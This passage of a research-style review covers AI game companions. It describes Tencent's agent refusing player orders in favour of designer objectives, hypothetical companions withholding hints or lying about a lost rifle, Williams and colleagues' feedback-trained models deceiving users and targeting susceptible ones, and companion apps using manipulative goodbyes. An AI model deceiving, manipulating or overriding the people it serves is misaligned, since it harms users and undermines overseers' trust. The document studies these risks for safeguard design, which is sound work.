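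A small language model called BERT-FID first splits the player's order into parts and labels the action and target of each. For "Hold position at the red door, I will grab the loot", it labels the door as the place to go and the player as the one who will take the loot. It also produces a confidence score. If the score is high, the order goes straight to the game. If it is low, a larger model writes a short Python program from basic actions such as moving, attacking and opening a door. Unlike a simple label, a program can include conditions and repetition.

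This arrangement works only if the small model is unsure about the right orders. Wei and colleagues therefore train it on two kinds of example. For orders that it should handle, it learns the correct labels in the usual way. For orders beyond its abilities, training rewards it for spreading its probability evenly. In simplified form, the quantity to minimize is

*L* = *L*<sub>supported</sub> − λ*H*<sub>unsupported</sub>

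*L*<sub>supported</sub> is the penalty for wrong labels on supported orders, with rare kinds of order weighted more heavily. *H* is the entropy of the model's answer to an unsupported order, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term.

For example, the companion can throw a grenade, smoke, food or water. Suppose a player says, "Throw me what I asked for earlier." The small model cannot determine what that was, so it should give each item a probability of about 25%, for an entropy of 1.39. A model that gave the grenade 97% and the others 1% each would have an entropy of only 0.17, and the companion might throw a grenade when the player had asked for water.

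Trying the small model first reduces the average delay. Suppose, for illustration, that the small model takes 20 milliseconds, the larger one takes 500, and 80% of orders are simple enough for the small model to handle alone. The average delay is then 120 milliseconds, compared with 500 if every order went to the larger model. Requiring a higher confidence score before accepting the small model's answer catches more errors, but it also sends more orders to the slower model. The scheme does not catch orders that the small model misinterprets with high confidence.

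To find "that tree", the companion compares the player's words with the labels of objects in the game and, if these yield too few candidates, with images of those objects. It then ranks the candidates by their distance from the player and the direction the player is facing. A request for a cardboard box behind the red sofa on the first floor of the motel takes three searches, first for the floor, then the sofa, then the box.

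Wei and colleagues tested the system on 2,550 spoken orders from 100 sessions with real players. Players marked each response with a thumbs up or down, and at least two experienced annotators reviewed the failures and supplied the correct action. The researchers report high reliability and strong adoption by players. The orders are realistic because people gave them during play. However, the method relies on players to notice mistakes, so if the companion takes cover behind the wrong tree and nobody objects, the test counts the action as correct. Accuracy on orders also doesn't show whether players did better in the match.

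### Tencent's agent that can refuse an order

Tencent's later shooter agent does not always obey players' orders. Jing-Wen Yang, who leads Tencent's intelligent character team, presented it to game developers in Cologne on 24 August 2026, using footage from the mobile game *Peacekeeper Elite*. Inven Global reported on the agent in *Tencent Unveils Shooter AI Agent That Rejects Player Orders*.

Like Ally, the agent has a slow part and a fast part. The slow part, a model that can read maps and text, chooses an intention and a short sequence of skills, such as walking to a car and then driving to the safe zone. The fast part, a set of policies, carries out the sequence until it ends or something interrupts it, so the slow model doesn't have to run at every moment. If an enemy appears on the way to the car, the agent drops the plan, fights, and then returns to the journey.

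Ally uses a behavior tree for its reflexes, whereas Tencent trained these skills by reinforcement learning. Yang gave the rewards for three of them:

| Skill | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Combat | 1 for eliminating the opponent | 0.01 per timestep |
| Driving | 1 for reaching the destination | 0.01 per timestep |
| Retreat, with attacking disabled | 0.01 per timestep survived | 1 for being eliminated |

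Eliminating an opponent earns a reward of 0.70 after 30 timesteps but only 0.40 after 60, so the combat skill learns to eliminate opponents quickly. None of the three rewards depends on a teammate, so the retreat skill, for instance, is not rewarded for staying near the player. Tencent also used no recordings of human play to train the skills. This leaves the slow model to handle almost all of the adaptation to a human partner.

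That model treats what the player says as one more piece of information. A classifier first filters out casual chat so that it doesn't disturb the current plan, and passes on requests and tactical suggestions. If the agent is badly hurt and the player calls for a retreat, the agent stops fighting, finds cover and heals. If the player tells it to find a vehicle while an exposed enemy is close by, it refuses and keeps shooting.

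Refusing an order can help the player. A player who asks for a vehicle may not have seen the enemy, and is unlikely to want a teammate to turn its back and die. An assistant in an assistance game might also depart from an order's literal wording, but only to serve its estimate of the player's goal. Tencent's model weighs the order against its personality, which can be aggressive, cautious or adaptive, and against objectives that designers wrote into its instructions, and it puts those objectives first when it refuses.

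Helping the player and trying to win the match usually require the same actions, since most players want to win. The two goals differ when the player has heard a second team approaching and wants to leave, or just wants to drive around the island. One safeguard would be for the agent to obey repeated orders, because repetition suggests that the player has considered the danger. Yang said that aligning an agent's language, intention and action, so that players can understand what it is doing and why, is an unsolved problem. Players need that understanding even more when the agent refuses an order, because without a clear reason they can't tell a refusal from a failure to hear.

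### Teammates and the question of goals

In November 2025, the French publisher Ubisoft presented Teammates, an experimental shooter in which the player talks to AI squadmates and a voice assistant called Jaspar. Luo and colleagues note that a few hundred players took part in a closed test and that Ubisoft ran no controlled study. In November 2026, the team behind Teammates became a Ubisoft subsidiary called Motherbrain, which is a sign of the company's commitment to the technology but not evidence of whether players benefited.

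Makers of all four systems promise more than obedience, but the systems differ in how much they have to infer:

| Companion | What it works out | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| PUBG Ally | Orders, some immediate needs, and whether an earlier preference still applies | Surviving and winning the match |
| F.A.C.U.L. | Which action and which object an order refers to | The player's order |
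| Tencent's shooter agent | Whether an order suits the current fight | Objectives in the agent's instructions |
| Teammates | What the player's spoken orders mean in the current situation | The mission that the game sets |

A player's immediate needs include things like more ammunition or help in a fight. NVIDIA emphasizes that Ally loots, fights and moves to support the player without constant prompting. Such help, like digging a foundation in Minecraft, can be useful but require very little inference, since nearly every player wants to survive.

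Better evidence of goal inference would come from a player with an unusual goal. For example, someone practicing with a sniper rifle would want the companion to leave distant enemies alone. If the companion noticed the player lining up long shots and held its fire, it would have inferred something about that particular player. None of the makers' examples shows this kind of inference, and in the closest one, the Beryl, the player had already asked.

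### Comparisons that could separate Ally from its parts

Kim and Son told NVIDIA that Krafton ran A/B tests during development, giving different players different versions at the same time, and also collected surveys and free comments. A/B tests are a sound way to choose the better of two Allies. But since every player in these tests has an Ally, they can't show whether having one is better than having an ordinary bot, a human stranger or no partner. Luo and colleagues likewise conclude that the field still needs controlled evidence. Researchers have separately studied PUBG's AI opponents, which do a different job from Allies.

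The most revealing comparison would be between Ally and an ordinary bot with the same behavior tree and a command wheel. The tree does Ally's moving and shooting, so players might be just as happy with the bot. Krafton could randomly assign players to Ally or the bot and compare how often they got the help they wanted. The difference would show what the language model adds, and whether that makes up for the chatter and the load on the graphics card. Krafton could test the memory the same way, by erasing the stored profile after each match for half of the players.

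Two weeks is also too short to judge a companion whose main attraction is that it gets to know the player. The internet café testers played long enough for the novelty to start wearing off, but Ally kept improving while they played. If their opinion of it stayed level, the improvements may have offset a loss of interest. Krafton could tell these effects apart by keeping one group on the same version for several months and following everyone who started, including those who stopped using it.

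## Engagement and manipulation: field studies, experiments and rules

A companion that learns about a player over several months could use that knowledge to help them or to keep them playing. These aims usually lead to the same behavior, since people return to games they enjoy. They conflict when the player would be better off with a shorter session, and the companion's behavior then depends on what its developers reward.

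### How the objective changes the help

In an invented example, a player is stuck at a locked door in a puzzle game, and the companion knows how to open it. If it gives a hint promptly, the player has a 90% chance of finishing the level and plays for 20 minutes. If it withholds the hint, the chance is 60% and the player stays for 35 minutes, much of it spent walking back and forth. Suppose finishing adds 1 to the companion's score and each minute of play adds *m*. The average scores are then

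prompt hint: 0.9 + 20*m*

withheld hint: 0.6 + 35*m*

Withholding help scores higher when 15*m* is more than 0.3, which means *m*, the value of each minute of play, is more than 0.02. Even at that small weight, 35 minutes of play are worth 0.7, compared with 1 for finishing.

A companion can also use goal inference to choose which hint to withhold. Suppose the player passes a side puzzle they hardly care about. With a hint they have a 90% chance of solving it in five minutes, and without one they give up after seven minutes and solve it only 20% of the time. Withholding this hint adds two minutes of play, so it is worthwhile only if a minute is worth more than 0.35 of a solved puzzle. The companion does better by helping with the side puzzle and withholding the hint about the door, because the player cares more about getting through the door. This requires the ability to infer goals, which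 researchers tried to give MindZero and AssistanceZero.

If developers included playing time in the reward, a companion could learn through reinforcement learning to withhold hints, without anyone programming it to. Players would have trouble noticing, since it would look just like a companion that doesn't know the answer.

Some commercial games already adjust their difficulty to keep people playing. *Personalized games*, a marketing paper, describes adjusting difficulty to suit a player's recent performance to try to raise engagement and retention. Unlike a discount or a notification, the change does not interrupt play. This is not evidence of harm, since a frustrated player may welcome an easier level. But it shows that a game can adjust its help to meet a business target without the player noticing.

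### Two field studies of AI opponents

In 2020, *PUBG: Battlegrounds* began adding AI opponents to some matches. These bots are separate from PUBG Ally, the teammate Krafton tested in 2026. In *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, published in *Information Systems Research*, Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu studied this change using records of 3,798 players from December 2019 to August 2020.

The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. After first meeting AI opponents, one group played only matches that included them, while the other group played only against humans. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra change in the first group is the effect of the AI opponents.

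Play increased, both overall and with friends, but the size of the increase depends on the figures used. The table compares estimates from the study's online appendices with the percentages in *Fake it until they make it*, a George Mason University article about the research.

| Weekly outcome | Increase in plain units | Increase from a model that allows for zeros | Increase in the university's article |
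|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 0.25 | 78% | 16.7% |
| Minutes played | 2.5 | – | 49.3% |
| Matches with friends | 0.13 | 83% | 8.8% |
| Minutes with friends | 1.5 | – | 27.7% |

The university's percentages closely match what you get by reading the paper's logarithmic-scale results directly as percentages. The appendices include a warning against this reading when many of the values are zero, as they are for players who skip a week. The apparent percentage can then change because the researchers count hours instead of minutes. The results in minutes are easier to interpret. Before the change, players in the first group averaged only about three minutes a week, so an extra two and a half minutes is a large relative gain but very little time.

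Part of the gain also comes from how the researchers defined the groups. A player can only meet an AI opponent by playing, so the first week of exposure always includes at least one match, while a week in the comparison group may include none. The later weeks are therefore better evidence. The share of matches played with friends rose by 34 percentage points in the first week, but by only 8 to 11 points in each of the next eight.

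The researchers found that earlier play did not consistently predict who would meet AI opponents or when, and their results held when they compared players with similar histories. However, a player whose friends have just returned to the game will play more and meet AI opponents sooner, and past records would not show this.

Yang, Wang and Qiu think the AI opponents made players feel more capable. The AI opponents were weak, and players could not tell them from humans during a match, so players could take easy wins as a sign of skill. The effect on play was stronger among novices, which fits this explanation. But the researchers measured confidence by the distance from which players eliminated opponents, and that distance could also rise because AI opponents are easier to hit.

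Researchers who studied a multiplayer racing game found the opposite. They also used difference-in-differences with matched players, but compared AI-powered opponents with older ones that followed fixed rules. After the AI opponents arrived, people on average played less and performed worse. The races became more immersive, which encouraged people to play, but also more competitive, which discouraged them. Skilled and competitive players responded better than others. Players were most engaged when their opponents were about as good as they were, and when AI made up a moderate share of the field.

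These results conflict less than they seem to, because AI opponents vary too much to have a single effect. PUBG replaced some human opponents with weak AI, while the racing game replaced simple opponents with more demanding ones. In both games, people probably played more when they had a reasonable chance of success.

Knowing that an opponent is a computer may also reduce players' enjoyment. Ito (2026), in *Game AI Not Fun?*, combined nine studies and found that people enjoyed playing against computers less than against humans, by a medium-to-large margin. Part of the gain in PUBG may therefore depend on players not knowing that they have beaten a computer. Yang told George Mason University that an obviously artificial opponent could make a win feel less valuable.

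Both field studies concern opponents, so they provide little evidence about how a companion would affect playing time. Neither was designed to measure harm. A player who stays longer may be having more fun or may be unable to stop, and playing time alone doesn't show which. Evidence of manipulation has to come from studies of how a system gets people to stay or to approve.

### Language models trained to please their users

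In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when its reward is the user's approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked with simulated users, who rated some of its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the conversations and training.

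They chose four situations in which they expected trouble. In one, the user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. Admitting the failure tends to earn a thumbs down, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another, users describe a temptation such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those who would reward it for doing so.

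The most worrying result is that a model can learn to single out users who are easy to influence. Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users in the therapy-like conversations into two groups, only one of which rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behavior. It gave everyone else suitable advice, so an average over all users would barely show the problem.

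The safeguards were unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety training did not help much, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies in the booking task, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change in the harmful models.

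A game companion could face a similar incentive. If it lost a rifle that a player had asked it to carry, it might earn a better rating by falsely saying that an enemy took the rifle. A model would need information like PUBG Ally's player profiles to treat susceptible players differently. Krafton has not said that it trains Ally on players' ratings, but choosing between versions based on testers' preferences creates a weaker form of the same incentive.

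Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and most of the harms they studied were more serious than losing a rifle in a game. The conversations had only one or two exchanges, and training became unstable when the researchers tried up to ten. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it didn't measure how often companies' products manipulate users this way.

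### Goodbyes that keep people talking

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied companion apps that people already use. These apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support through conversation, and many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and two people classified the app's reply.

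The replies were manipulative in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31.2%.

This audit shows what the apps wrote, but not why. Clingy replies could come from training that rewards long conversations, from developers' instructions or from a character that a user designed to be possessive. Flourish differs from the other apps in more than its business model, so its clean record does not prove that the profit motive causes the problem.

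De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye message. The companion gave one of six replies at random, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was worded slightly differently in this experiment.

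| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 s | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 s | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 s | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 s | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 s | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim to exist only for the user | 42 s | 0.9 | 70 |

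The researchers' main figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages. The most effective reply kept people about six times as long as the neutral one, or 82 seconds longer. That delay is small for one goodbye but could add up for someone who uses the app every day.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but left enjoyment almost unchanged, so greater enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. The reply worked about as well after a five-minute chat as after 15 minutes, so it does not depend on a long relationship. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In these, 75% of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were replying only out of politeness.

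People recognized the most effective reply as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were not measurably more likely to say they would leave the app or warn others about it. A company that relied on complaints to catch manipulation would therefore remove replies in which the companion grabs the user's arm, but keep this one.

When a player says "last match for me", a game companion could try to keep them playing by replying that it has just remembered where to find a rare weapon. Game companions can already speak, remember and time their remarks well enough to do this. But a match has a natural end, and players expect a shooter's squadmate to help them win rather than to be their friend. A squadmate may also have a good reason to delay a player, for instance if they would lose their progress by quitting now.

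Most research on game companions has not examined whether they manipulate players, so the evidence that they might comes from related products. None of the trials with Overcooked partners, the Minecraft assistant or LeagueBot tested whether a companion can pressure people into playing longer. Yang, Gui and Chen ran a scenario experiment with 272 people on companions that offer unprompted information in team battle games, and measured satisfaction.

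### When the companion changes what the player wants

So far, the player's goal has stayed the same while the companion worked for or against it. A companion might also change the player's goal and then score well on the new one.

Suppose players sit down one evening to finish a story, and the companion's help gives them a 60% chance of doing so. The companion could instead promote the game's daily challenges, which nearly everyone completes. Half of the players get hooked on the challenges and forget the story, and 95% of them succeed at their new goal. The other half lose some time to the challenges, and their chance of finishing the story falls to 50%.

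If developers score the companion on what players want at the end of the evening, its average rises from 0.60 to 0.73 (half of 0.95 plus half of 0.50). If they score it on what players wanted when they sat down, its average falls to 0.25. The companion has said nothing false, and the players who switched may well give it a good rating.

Assistance games assume that a person's goals are fixed, so they don't protect against an AI that changes those goals. One scenario in Williams and colleagues' experiment comes close to this case. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience in the simulation and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead, which improved its later ratings. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic, and the model changed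 what users did rather than what they valued.

Scoring the companion only on the player's original goal would create a different problem, because goals can change. A player who starts out wanting to finish the story may discover that they love fishing, and a companion that kept pushing them back to the story wouldn't be helping them. Researchers can't tell discovery from manipulation without knowing what the player would have come to want without the companion's influence. They can't observe this for an individual, but they can estimate it for a group by comparing players who have the companion with similar players who don't.

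### Does playing a game count as consent?

Game designers can reply that games are supposed to create new desires. People buy a farming game hoping to come to care about virtual crops for a while. Designers also withhold hints because a puzzle is more satisfying to solve without help. On this view, a player who starts the game has agreed to all of these design choices.

This argument has merit, and it can even justify a companion's silence at the locked door if the player has chosen a setting that lets them struggle. But people can only agree to what they know about. A player who accepted fewer hints for the sake of the puzzle has not agreed to the companion withholding hints because longer play benefits the company.

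PUBG's AI opponents meet this standard fairly well. According to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends*, players knew that some opponents were AI, and those who preferred human opponents could choose modes without AI. Players can less easily consent to a companion that aims to increase engagement, because that aim is hidden behind what looks like ordinary help.

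Consent is also weaker when the player is a child. A ten-year-old may know that a companion is a computer program and still not understand that a company can have a commercial reason to make it sound sad when they leave. Parents can consent on a child's behalf, but they rarely hear the child's conversations with the companion.

Spending is a separate problem because its cost lasts after the game is over. If a companion knows that a player has lost to the same boss six times and mentions a sword in the shop, the advice may be useful. But the player takes it as a teammate's opinion, and the companion could have suggested a free tactic instead. Players who agree to be entertained have not also agreed to a sales pitch from a character who appears to be on their side.

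### What the rules cover in December 2026

California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting Requirements* (2025), it covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Users can bring civil claims.

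The law exempts a bot that is a feature of a video game if it only gives replies about that game, according to the bill text on LegiScan. The bot must also be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation about anything else unrelated to the game. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the exemption among changes that caused the bill to lose some of its support.

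This exception depends on what a companion talks about, which is a poor indicator of whether it manipulates players. A companion that withholds hints to prolong play is exempt if it discusses only the game, while one that chats about a player's bad day at school loses the exemption, even if it is kind and lets the player leave. Whether the law covers PUBG Ally would depend on how far it can pursue such a conversation and whether it meets the law's general definition.

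New York enacted its law earlier in 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the law's definition, unlike California's, refers to whether a chatbot keeps a user's history and starts conversations unprompted. These features are closer to what a companion would need to influence a particular player, and Ally has both.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban covers games, but only where the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Keeping a player in front of a locked door for fifteen extra minutes is very unlikely to meet that threshold, but a companion that repeatedly pushed a child into large purchases might.

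China's rules focus on emotional attachment. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government departments issued them on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. They apply to AI services offered to the public that imitate human personality and communication in continuous emotional interaction, according to Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). For minors, the services may not produce content that encourages unsafe behavior, triggers extreme emotions or promotes harmful habits. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists emotional dependency among the risks that led to the rules.

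According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the draft of these rules barred providers of "emotional companionship services" from obstructing users who wanted to leave, and required them to stop the interaction on request. Providers also had to assess users' dependence on the product and intervene when they found signs of addiction. The draft did not define "emotional companionship services", so it was unclear whether a talkative squadmate would count. A companion that only fights and carries ammunition would presumably fall outside the rules, whatever its objective.

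### Safeguards and how to test them

Developers could keep engagement out of the companion's reward and train it only to help with the player's goal. In the locked-door example, this sets *m* to zero, and the companion gives the hint. But they would also have to ignore engagement when choosing which version to release. A studio might train ten companions without any reward for playing time, then release the one whose players stay longest. If one of the ten happens to be slow with hints, the studio has a good chance of choosing it. This matters for any company that tests versions on its players and, like Krafton, is considering how a companion might make money.

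Replacing engagement with players' ratings is not enough either. Williams and colleagues trained models to earn a thumbs up, with no reward for time or spending, and the models learned to deceive people to get it. Measures of the player's actual goal, such as whether they finished the level, are harder to fake, but they work only when the goal is known.

Telling players that a companion is an AI is easy but reveals little. Participants in the goodbye experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and the manipulative replies still kept them in the conversation. Players would learn more if the company disclosed what it rewards, for example that it chooses between versions of the companion by how long people play. Even this helps only if players read the disclosure and can turn the companion off or switch to another.

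An exit button alone doesn't make it easy to leave. The goodbye experiment had a prominent "End Conversation" button, though people had to confirm their choice, and many stayed because the companion had made them curious or because they felt rude leaving. A better rule would allow the companion only one friendly farewell after a goodbye, plus a warning if the player is about to lose progress. A developer can write this rule in an afternoon, and a regulator can check it by saying goodbye 200 times, as De Freitas and colleagues did. However, the rule would not address hints withheld earlier in the session.

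Asking players about regret could reveal some of that harm. A studio could randomly assign players different versions of a companion and ask them the next day whether they had played longer or spent more than they wanted. If one version produces longer sessions and more regret, the extra time probably didn't benefit players. The studio would also need to ask people who stopped playing. It should report results separately for children, heavy spenders and other groups, because harm to 2% of players might barely change an overall average.

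Developers should not train the companion on players' survey answers. A companion rewarded for low regret might learn to reassure players that their evening was well spent, because that is easier than helping them spend it well. The survey is more trustworthy if outsiders run it and the companion has no record of it.

Measuring regret also fails to identify players whose goals the companion has changed, because they may be happy with the result. To detect such changes, researchers could ask people what they want from a game and how much time and money they want to spend on it, randomly assign some of them a companion, and ask again several months later. If the answers of players with the companion shifted further towards long sessions and purchases than those of players without it, the companion would be the likely cause. The researchers could then show players their earlier answers and ask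 which ones they stand by.
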